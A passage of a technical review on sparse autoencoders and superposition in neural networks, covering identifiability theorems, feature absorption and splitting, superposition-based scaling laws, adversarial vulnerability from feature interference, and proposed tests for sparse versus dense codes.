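In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) try to close the gap between linear mixing and sparse recovery. They consider a network that predicts a label from an input, where the label's log-probabilities depend on $r$ independent linear combinations of the features. If the layer has at least $r$ dimensions, every optimal network represents those combinations linearly, though its spare dimensions can contain anything. Recovering individual features requires further assumptions, which differ between two regimes.

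| | Complete regime | Sparse regime |
|---|---|---|
| How the data arise | the label comes first, then the features, as when someone thinks of a digit and draws it | the features come first, then the label, as when someone labels a photograph |
| Feature values | non-negative, with an exponential distribution within each class | at most $k$ nonzero |
| Dimensions | $m = d = r$ | $m \ge r$, but $d$ can exceed $m$ |
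| Further conditions | non-negative activations of fixed variance, with the least possible energy | the matrix that forms the $r$ combinations has a spark above $2k$ |
| Result | each neuron represents one feature | the feature values are unique, given the learned directions |

In the complete regime, representing each feature with a separate neuron keeps energy lower, because mixing non-negative features raises the average activation. Suppose two independent features each have mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that copies one of them has an average squared activation of 2. A neuron that computes $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$ has the same variance but an average squared activation of 3. The difference $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt2$ would have an average squared activation of only 1, but it can be negative, and the theorem requires non-negative activations.

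The sparse regime is closer to superposition, but there the compression is possible because the labels depend on the features only through $r$ combinations, and the layer has room for all of them. In the usual account of superposition, a network needs more independent quantities than it has dimensions, so $m < r$. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best code is then generally nonlinear, but their proof assumes that the possible feature values fill a region of the $d$-dimensional space, which strictly sparse values don't. Neither theorem therefore covers strictly sparse features with $m < r$, the case that matters most for the sparse-packing view.

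The sparse theorem also doesn't show how to find the directions. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse readout trained with the true values recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested. Unsupervised dictionary learning, which also had to find the directions, had an average correlation with the true features of about 0.86 when one feature was active at a time, and a notably lower one when more were active.

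### What sparse autoencoders converge to

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a simpler encoder than these theorems allow and minimises a different objective. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, and assumes that the features are independent and non-negative.

If some features form opposite pairs and the others each have their own dimension, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the latents can still have the wrong values. Suppose one feature has its own dimension and the value 0.5, while two opposite features have the values 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite features partly cancel, so the three latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the strongest feature's latent (0.2) is smaller than the weakest feature's (0.5).

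Cui and colleagues state that the true directions are also optimal for triangles and other regular shapes, but this can't be right in general. If two features in a triangle both have the value 1, the SAE returns only half of the activation vector. Making all its weights slightly larger reduces this error and adds almost none on inputs with one active feature.

They also prove that, in the limit where two features are almost never active together, the SAE recovers the true features and this solution is unique for a dictionary of the right size. This condition is much stronger than requiring each feature to be rare. With 50 of 100,000 features active on average, each is active on one input in 2,000, but the chance that an input has at most one active feature is about $10^{-20}$.

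The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. An $m$-dimensional space has room for at most $2m$ such directions, or 8,192 in 4,096 dimensions, so the theorem can't cover 100,000 features however rare they are. Offsets and TopK can remove some positive overlaps, so real SAEs may recover more features than this limit allows.

In a test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer. They also proposed weighting high-variance dimensions more heavily in the loss. This weighting raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the layers of a small Pythia model, although such scores don't measure whether the true features were recovered.

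Other training methods have better guarantees. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under a particular statistical model, an SAE variant that adapts its offsets during training can recover every feature, even when features outnumber dimensions.

Training can also get stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang et al., 2025) shows that training SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders is a piecewise biconvex problem. While the set of active latents stays fixed, the loss is convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder and in the decoder for a fixed encoder, but not in both together. For example, $(1 - uv)^2$ is convex in $u$ and in $v$ separately, but it is zero at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and 1 halfway between them.

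Such problems can have several equally good solutions, as well as spurious minima, where training stops even though a better solution exists. According to Shi and colleagues, the analysis also helps explain dead latents and absorption. Like the other negative results, it shows what can go wrong in a model of training but doesn't establish how often these failures occur.

### Animals and dogs

Hierarchical features are a problem even when training is perfect. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so "dog" never occurs without "animal" and the condition of varied supports fails. Let "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular unit directions $w_a$ and $w_d$, and let each feature have the value 1 when active. Suppose 2% of inputs mention a dog, 8% mention another animal and the rest mention no animal.

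The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. An alternative dictionary replaces the "dog" direction with $(w_a + w_d)/\sqrt2$, which represents "dog" and "animal" together. Its readout direction for "animal" is $w_a - w_d$, so the "animal" latent is 1 for other animals and $1 - 1 = 0$ for dogs. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but their L1 penalties differ.

| Latents | Total on a dog | Total on another animal | Average over inputs |
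|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | 2 | 1 | 0.120 |
| "animal except dogs" and "dog and animal" | 1.41 | 1 | 0.108 |

The wrong dictionary has a lower penalty than the correct one. Its latent for "dog" has taken over part of the feature "animal", which is called absorption. Shi and colleagues describe a similar calculation by Chanin and others, in which the dictionary moves gradually from the correct solution to the wrong one. The penalty falls at every step, so there is no barrier to keep training from reaching the wrong solution.

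Splitting one latent into several narrower ones can also lower the penalty. Suppose the other animals are all cats, with a perpendicular direction of their own. The correct dictionary then has three latents, two of which are active for each animal, and an average penalty of 0.20. A dictionary with only two latents, "dog and animal" and "cat and animal", also reconstructs everything and has an average penalty of 0.14, but it has no latent for animals in general.

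A dictionary can split a feature into several latents even when the feature contains no narrower ones. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data made from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, with each cluster counted as one feature. For a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary.

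Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too small. If only one latent is available for the original animals and dogs, the direction $w_a$ leaves an average squared error of 0.020, all from dogs. Turning it about 13 degrees towards $w_d$ reduces the error to 0.015, so the best single latent is "animal" with a little "dog" mixed in. Here the mixing comes from minimizing reconstruction error rather than from the sparsity penalty. A larger dictionary would eliminate hedging but create more opportunities for splitting and absorption.

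These examples assume that sparse features generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) instead studies the constraints that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, so its analysis also applies to data without such features.

### How common these errors are

The best measurements concern absorption. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Chanin and others on first letters in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an $F_1$ score of 0.81 (1 would be perfect), but was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average for other letters, by more than 6. Setting any other latent to zero changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from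 the "short" latent.

Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 35% and were higher in larger and sparser ones. These figures come from one spelling task and depend on three thresholds the experimenters chose. They also include only cases where a single latent does most of the absorbing, so they aren't an estimate of the rate for features in general.

The evidence on splitting is less systematic. In GPT-2 small, at least ten latents split a yes-or-no property of word order between them, and each responded to a small group of prompts with no obvious meaning. Separately, Leask and others trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active per direction, it explained 55% of the variance. Many of the original latents therefore seem to be combinations of simpler ones, although the experiment doesn't show whether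 the network uses those simpler latents.

Shi and colleagues give no comparable rate for hedging. Hedging is hard to measure because a network may itself merge features that usually occur together. A merged latent would then describe the network correctly, even though it wouldn't match a researcher's list of features.

### Tests with known features

Artificial data avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features. When Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, dictionaries often explained much of the variance but recovered the features poorly. A 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, resembles language more closely because it includes hierarchies, correlations, and a few common features among many rare ones. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but its dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, so even a perfect dictionary could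 contain only a quarter of the features.

Here too, good reconstruction didn't guarantee good latents. Encoders that select latents one at a time reconstructed the activations well but matched the true features poorly, because they used the overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error.

In a later study, Chanin paired each latent with a different true feature and found average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79. The latents had the best directions at one sparsity level but were active on the right inputs at a different one, and a single recovery score can hide this difference. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare, since Korznikov and colleagues let several features match the same latent and counted only cosines above 0.8.

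### What we can check in a real network

Klindt and colleagues tested whether activations add linearly by comparing an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its activations for each object alone. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, whereas adding the images' pixels gave no such improvement. This supports linearity for a few pairs of objects, but does not show that it holds for every feature in a layer.

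With labelled text, we can check which properties occur together. Hierarchies such as "dog" and "animal" fail the condition of varied supports by definition, though the network doesn't have to represent them as two separate features. We can't check the spark of the true directions without knowing them, and testing a fitted dictionary would only measure that dictionary's spark. The number of active features is also unknown. Zhou and Klindt regard the largest gap in their theory as whether a true sparse process generates the data, and suggest that this may be a philosophical question.

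If networks recover the same underlying features, neurons that are easy to interpret should be more likely to have a close counterpart in another network. This was true in all twelve comparisons between four image models, and more weakly in language models. In recordings from two monkeys, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. This indirect test concerns neurons rather than dictionaries, and easily interpreted neurons could also match because they detect simple patterns in the input.

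*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This definition doesn't refer to true features, so researchers can estimate identifiability on a real network by comparing runs with different random seeds. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are correct. In the example of animals and dogs, every run that reaches the lowest penalty returns the same wrong dictionary.

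## Whether interference governs loss and errors in trained networks

We can't list a trained network's true features, but interference between them should still have measurable effects. A wider layer should make smaller errors, because its features overlap less. An attacker should be able to exploit the overlaps, and spreading the same features over more neurons should improve accuracy.

### Loss and width

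A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that interference explains much of this pattern. When a layer with $m$ dimensions stores many more than $m$ features, the overlap between two well-spaced directions is typically about $1/\sqrt m$, so quadrupling the width halves the overlaps. If the network's offsets shrink in proportion, every false reading halves too, and the squared error falls to a quarter. The loss is then proportional to $1/m$.

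To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the toy autoencoder on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrank the vectors for rare features to almost zero, so the network stored only the common ones. Reversing the decay pushed every vector towards a length of 1, so the network stored all the features.

Without superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. If the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha > 1$, the total frequency of all features after the first $m$ falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha = 1.2$, making the layer ten times as wide would reduce the loss by only 37%, compared with 90% if the loss is proportional to $1/m$.

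The networks that stored every feature came close to the second figure. Their loss fell as $m^{-1.01}$ when feature frequencies declined exponentially with rank, $m^{-1.0}$ when they followed a power law, and $m^{-0.89}$ when they declined linearly. At a given width, networks with more superposition also had lower loss. Because the experimenters changed the weight decay and kept the data the same, this is causal evidence, though only for the toy network.

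The exponent changes when a few features are much more common than the rest. Only about $m^2/2$ directions can all have the smallest possible overlap, so rarer features have to crowd together, and their total frequency falls as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Across their experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha_m}$ with

$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\; 2(\alpha - 1)\}$$

The exponent therefore stays near 1 up to $\alpha = 1.5$ and reaches 2 at $\alpha = 2$. This result is empirical rather than derived, and it is slightly puzzling. If the loss were the sum of a term for well-spaced features and a term for crowded ones, the slower-falling term would eventually dominate, and the formula would have a minimum instead of a maximum. The experiments may not have reached that point. Most used 1,000 features and widths of 10 to 100, and $m^2/2$ exceeds 1,000 at a width of 45.

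### The exponent in language models

Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation vector into scores for the next token. They fitted the loss on four text collections with

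$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ depends on the text and the model family but not on the width. The fit gave $\alpha_m = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. A similar calculation from the published scaling law for the Chinchilla models gave $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

These exponents count against the alternative explanation that the loss comes from rarer tokens the model doesn't represent. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1. If a model of width $m$ with a vocabulary of 50,000 represented only the $m$ most common tokens, increasing the width from 1,000 to 4,000 would reduce the total frequency of the missing tokens by 35%. With an exponent of 0.91, the part of the loss that depends on width falls by 72%, close to the 75% that the interference account predicts.

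But the wider models also have more layers. For the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$. Since it is also roughly proportional to $m^2$ times the number of layers, a model four times as wide has about twice as many layers. Some of the improvement must come from these extra layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the loss from limited depth happens to fall at a similar rate. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to $1/m$, for example because a wider network averages the noise of more units doing the same job. According to Liu and colleagues, those theories mainly apply to networks with more capacity than their data require, which language models may not have.

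They also measured the overlaps between token directions, whose mean square fell roughly as $1/m$. This is weak evidence, because random directions would give the same result, and with a vocabulary much larger than the width, no set of directions can have a much lower average. Tokens are also a poor substitute for hidden features, because a model has one direction per token in its output matrix whether or not its hidden layers use superposition. The fitted exponent therefore agrees with the theory, but the evidence is correlational and the link to interference between hidden features is an assumption.

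### How small overlaps add up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, such as a photograph with added noise too faint for people to see. Superposition may explain why such small changes can be enough. Unrelated features that overlap with the target feature can each shift its measured value a little in the same direction, and these shifts add up.

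Take 100 features in 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 and overlaps of about 0.2 in size. Suppose the attacker can change the feature values by a total length of 0.1. Spending all of it on the target feature raises the target's reading by 0.1. Spreading it over the 99 other features changes each by only 0.01, which adds 0.002 to the reading if the signs are chosen well, but the 99 contributions add up to 0.2. In general, the largest change that a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can make to the reading of feature $i$ is

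$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{C_i}}$$

where $C_i$ is the feature's capacity, its share of the layer's dimensions. On ordinary inputs few features are active, and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can activate many at once and make them all agree.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes their toy autoencoder more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They found the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with a more general attack on 30 networks trained at different levels of sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in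 opposite pairs, probably because a feature can't create a false reading of its opposite.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparse networks look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active, so the true effect may be larger than the measured one.

### Attacks when width equals the number of classes

Classifiers allow a cleaner test because the matrix that computes the class scores contains a known direction for each class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues designed an artificial task for *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Every input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer of width $m$. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's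 answer but not the correct answer, which the experimenters could check by adding up the evidence again.

For example, suppose four classes lie in a plane at right angles to their neighbours, so that classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do 2 and 4. If their totals are 1, 0.8, 0.15 and 0, class 1 scores $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$ and class 2 scores 0.8, so the network correctly picks class 1. If an attacker adds 0.1 to the evidence for class 3, the score for class 1 falls to 0.75 and the network switches to class 2, even though class 1 still has the largest total and the evidence for classes 1 and 2 is unchanged.

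Stevinson and colleagues found attacks by following the gradient, and these closely matched the best attack calculated from the class directions, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. The match would be just as good if the directions were perpendicular, because in a linear network the calculated attack is the gradient of the difference between two scores.

The controls are more informative. When the width equalled the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested. With perpendicular directions, each class's score depends only on that class's total, so the network's answer can change only when the correct answer does. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the width and the number of classes separately and measured accuracy under attack.

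| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also narrows the gap between the two highest-scoring classes, which could explain part of the fall in accuracy along each row. It can't explain the whole fall, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two. In another control, the experimenters kept one class perpendicular to the rest during training, and attacks between the other classes then didn't change the evidence for that class.

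This is good causal evidence that overlap can create adversarial examples, but it doesn't always do so. For example, three classes whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane overlap, but each class's score is 1.5 times its own total minus half the sum of all three totals. The amount subtracted is the same for every class, so the class with the largest total always has the highest score. The effect of overlap therefore depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

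The arrangement of classes also affects whether an attack on one network works on another. When classes were independent in the training data, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

### The same test on images

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images, inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores. For a dataset with ten classes, they gave this layer 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. They used the class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The average correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. Some correlation is almost unavoidable in two dimensions, because any movement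 towards the target also changes the other classes' scores by amounts that depend on those classes' directions.

The most important result for the theory is that the attacks were almost as successful at width 10 as at width 2. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, although the average overlap between class directions, measured as a cosine, fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%.

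Stevinson and colleagues take the flat accuracy as a sign that vulnerability doesn't come from a general lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with width. But judging by the same figures, overlap between class directions doesn't seem to be the main reason these classifiers fail. Attacks may exploit interference in earlier layers, or weaknesses unrelated to superposition. The finding that attacks stop succeeding at full width is therefore about the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary.

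### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If overlaps cause vulnerability, making a network robust should reduce them. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which it learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension in toy networks. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

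They also studied ResNet18, an image classifier, using versions trained against adversarial attacks of different strengths. Since nobody knows its features, they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for more robust versions. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training might also make the activations less varied, or reduce the number of features active on each image. The autoencoders would then reconstruct the activations better even if the features overlapped as much as before.

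Attacked images also activated more latents than clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 to 351 under an attack that takes many small steps, but only to 128 under a one-step attack. This fits the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features at once. It could also mean that the SAE describes unfamiliar activations poorly.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi examined which features the robust toy networks lose. Of the 100 features, 30 had values six times as large as usual, and the other 70 had values a fifth as large. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training removed none at the two sparsest.

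The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. By the paper's formula, an attack at the sparsest level has a length of about 0.9, while the small features never exceed 0.2. An attacker can therefore overwrite any of these features, so adversarial training would favor dropping them even if every direction were perpendicular. This suggests that robust networks may have less superposition because they store fewer features, rather than because overlap made them vulnerable. Adversarial training also removed more features than ordinary training did when all features were the same size. However, Elimadi worked only with toy networks and doesn't separate the two explanations in that case.

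### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They train an SAE and calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the shares. If four latents have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, $F$ is about 2.6, since one latent does most of the work. Dividing $F$ by the width gives the measure of superposition, with values above 1 meaning more effective features than neurons.

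In small classifiers and ResNet-18, adversarial training tended to increase $F$ when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity, and to reduce it when the task was hard or the network was small. This contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition.

The result from Bereska and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and their ResNet18 had to distinguish the thousand or so categories of ImageNet, whereas Bereska and colleagues used simpler sets of images with ten classes. Capacity may have been scarce in both of the earlier experiments. In a network with room to spare, additional features don't have to overlap, so a higher feature count need not mean more interference.

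Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but four independent features with unequal shares need four perpendicular directions, not 2.6. The formula doesn't include the latents' directions, so $F$ is the same whether or not they overlap. If a dictionary splits one feature into ten equally active latents, that feature counts as ten in $F$. In toy networks with known features, $F$ correlated at 0.94 with a measure based on the weights. It can therefore track superposition when the SAE recovers the features well, but whether SAEs do so in trained networks is uncertain.

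One result with this measure does fit the sparse-packing view. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the number of effective features did not exceed the number of neurons, even when Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks. This is probably because the inputs to these tasks aren't sparse.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network until it had nearly converged, then split each neuron into two or four. Each new neuron kept a different part of the original's input weights, with the rest set to zero. Copying the output weights would have increased the number of nonzero weights, so they removed the smallest weights to keep that number the same. They then trained the split and original networks for the same length of time.

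The first experiments used logical tasks in which the answer is "yes" if all four inputs in any one group are on. With eight groups and eight neurons, the original network was 78.7% accurate. Splitting every neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Even a random split can help, because it makes interference between groups rarer. Two groups interfere in a neuron that reads all eight of their inputs. After each neuron is randomly split in two, all eight inputs stay connected to a particular new neuron with probability $1/2^8$. There are twice as many neurons, so such interference becomes 128 times rarer. But a random split can also break up a group. The four inputs of one group stay together in a given neuron's split with probability $1/8$, so with eight neurons, about a third of the groups would not stay together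 in any of them. This may be why random splits did less well.

Splitting also improved accuracy in image classification, most of all in the narrowest networks. The gains grew with the number of classes, as we would expect if interference was limiting performance. However, keeping related inputs together worked no better than splitting them at random. Either the grouping method didn't find the network's features, or much of the gain came from something other than separating features.

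A wider network also has more ReLUs, so it can compute more complicated functions whether or not its features interfere. Kong and colleagues partly addressed this with a control that had the same number of neurons and nonzero weights, but in which neurons split from the same original neuron could share inputs. The control generally did worse. They also report that accuracy improved most where the weight vectors of different neurons became least similar. Some of this drop in similarity is automatic, because two vectors with no nonzero entries in common are always perpendicular. The experiments show that splitting neurons improves accuracy in these small networks, but the evidence that it works by reducing interference is partly correlational.

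The split networks are small weight-sparse models, with most possible connections set to zero. They run every neuron on every input, so results from them don't test Elhage and colleagues' prediction that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition. Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't test the prediction either, because a model with more experts also has more weights in which to store information.

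## Experiments that would tell a sparse code from a dense one

The simplest experiment is to plot a histogram of a neuron's activations. A neuron that represents one rare feature is near zero on most inputs and large on a few, so its histogram has a sharp peak and long tails. But packed sparse codes and dense codes can both produce a bell curve, so a bell curve doesn't show which kind of code the neuron belongs to.

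### Why neuron histograms fail

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a histogram are. It is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3.

Suppose a neuron adds up many independent features with the same weight $c$. Each is active with probability $p$, and its active values are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. On inputs with $K$ active features, the activation $x$ is Gaussian with variance $c^2K$, so its average fourth power is $3c^4K^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

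$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2} - 3 = \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[K^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K]^2} - 3 = \frac{3\operatorname{Var}(K)}{\mathbb{E}[K]^2} = \frac{3(1-p)}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

where $k$ is the average number of active features. With $k = 50$, the excess is 0.06. All of it comes from variation in how many features are active. If exactly 50 were active on every input, the neuron would be perfectly Gaussian, however rare each feature was.

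With 10,000 inputs, the measured kurtosis of Gaussian data varies by about 0.05 from sample to sample, which would nearly hide an excess of 0.06. A million inputs would reveal the excess but not its cause, because a dense Gaussian code whose variance differs by about 14% between inputs has the same excess. Unequal weights help a little; Gaussian weights, for example, triple the excess to 0.18.

Elhage and colleagues point out that sums of many sparse variables look increasingly Gaussian because of the central limit theorem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports an average kurtosis close to 3, the value for a Gaussian, for neurons in a Llama model, measured on inputs that share a concept. This result is consistent with either a dense code or a packed sparse one.

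The sparse structure is much easier to see along a feature's own direction. In the earlier layer with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions and 50 active at once, the reading of one feature along its direction has an excess kurtosis of about 9 if the active values are Gaussian. But we don't know the directions in advance, and a search through enough of them will find some unusual ones even in a finite sample of Gaussian data. So we need to run the same search on data with no features.

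### Real activations against a Gaussian surrogate

To make such data, we measure the mean $\bar h$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a layer's activations and draw random vectors

$$g = \bar h + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The surrogate has the same variance as the real activations in every direction, but no sparse features. We then train identical dictionaries on the real activations, on the surrogate and on an untrained network's activations for the same text. For each, we plot the unexplained variance against the number of active latents.

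If the layer packs sparse features, reconstructing the real activations should take far fewer latents than reconstructing the surrogate with the same error. If the code is dense and roughly Gaussian, the two curves should nearly coincide. The untrained network controls for sparse structure that comes from the text.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports parts of this test, comparing GPT-2 small activations with random Gaussian data in 768 dimensions. With the number of active latents fixed, reconstruction error fell with dictionary size $N$ roughly as $N^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 and $N^{-0.04}$ for the Gaussian data. A dictionary ten times as large therefore cuts the error by about 45% for GPT-2 and 9% for the Gaussian data.

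This looks like good evidence of sparse structure, but the paper doesn't describe a match to GPT-2's covariance, so unequal variances might explain much of the difference without any sparse features. Choosing the best of $N$ random directions in $m$ dimensions removes roughly $2\ln N/m$ of the remaining squared length, so $K$ choices leave about $N^{-2K/m}$ of the original. With $K = 32$ and $m = 768$, the exponent is −0.08, not far from the measured −0.04. If most of the variance were in 250 dimensions, the exponent would be −0.26.

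Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of their Gaussian controls to those of the data, but not the full covariance. GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word vectors, showed a smaller advantage over its control than their artificial sparse data did. Both the word vectors and the control became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

The shape of the error curve also matters. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) studies how a scaling law of the form

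$$L(N, K) = A(K)\,N^{-\alpha(K)} + B(K)$$

varies between layers. The last term is a floor that a larger dictionary does not remove at a given number of active latents. In Gemma 2 9B, according to Shi and colleagues, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fits the unexplained fraction as $0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317}$. At a million latents this gives 0.22, of which 85% is the floor.

A dense component could explain the floor, and "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that some of the activations might be unstructured Gaussian noise. But a purely sparse code could also produce an apparent floor if it had more active features than the dictionary has active latents. The floor is also an extrapolation beyond the measured dictionary sizes.

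### Counting bits

Description length combines error and sparsity in one number. We fix the error and count the bits needed to send an activation vector to someone who already has the dictionary. With $K$ of $N$ latents active and $b$ bits for each value, the cost is about

$$\log_2\binom{N}{K} + Kb$$

Identifying 50 active latents out of 100,000 takes 616 bits, as before, and storing their values at 8 bits each adds 400, for a total of 1,016. A Gaussian vector with equal variance in each of 4,096 dimensions needs about 6,800 bits at 10% error. A dictionary that reached the same error with 1,016 bits would have captured a great deal of structure.

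Here too the surrogate needs the right covariance. If one direction held 99% of the variance, a Gaussian code could reach an error of 10% with about two bits by encoding only that direction. Some layers have such a direction. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that a dictionary with 64 active latents left 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 15% of the variance outside the main direction. Going from 32 to 128 active latents lowered the unexplained share outside the main direction from 18% to 11%. Without a matching curve for a surrogate, we can't tell whether that is a large improvement. It would be safest to remove the main direction before making the surrogate.

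*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) compares autoencoders trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Among autoencoders with equal error, the one that gave the shortest description had an intermediate number of active latents. The paper suggests that this is because the true features are sparse, but the result is about digit images, not a language model's code.

A more recent comparison favours features with several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the activations of DINOv3, an image model, using blocks of latents that switch on together. The blocks needed fewer bits than ordinary SAE latents at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. This supports a code in which few features are active at once but many features have more than one dimension. Neither comparison includes a covariance-matched surrogate.

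Cruder methods also explain a lot of variance. K-means replaces each activation vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres, which amounts to one active latent per input. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that it explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as a basic SAE. StefanHex doesn't consider this evidence for or against SAEs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE latents, weighted by rarity, with whitening on a practical task. Whitening uses only the covariance of the activations, rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. It did as well as the latents or better on two knowledge-graph datasets. On two collections of formal mathematics, whitening and a random dictionary with the same sparsity both scored more than 0.1 below the SAE, on a scale from 0 to 1. Covariance can therefore account for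 the SAE's performance on the knowledge graphs, but neither covariance nor sparsity alone accounts for its performance on the mathematics.

### Two features together and alone

If shared directions cause interference, we should be able to produce it deliberately. Choose two properties, A and B, and write matched texts that contain neither, only A, only B, or both. Let $r$ be the reading of A in each case. Two differences are informative:

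$$\text{leakage} = r_{B} - r_{\text{neither}}, \qquad \text{interaction} = r_{AB} - r_{A} - r_{B} + r_{\text{neither}}$$

If the activation vector is a sum of feature directions and the readout is linear, the leakage equals B's value times its overlap with the readout vector, and the interaction is zero. For an overlap of 0.3, the earlier readings of 0, 1, 0.3 and 1.3 give a leakage of 0.3 and no interaction. A nonzero interaction would mean that the network also responds to the combination.

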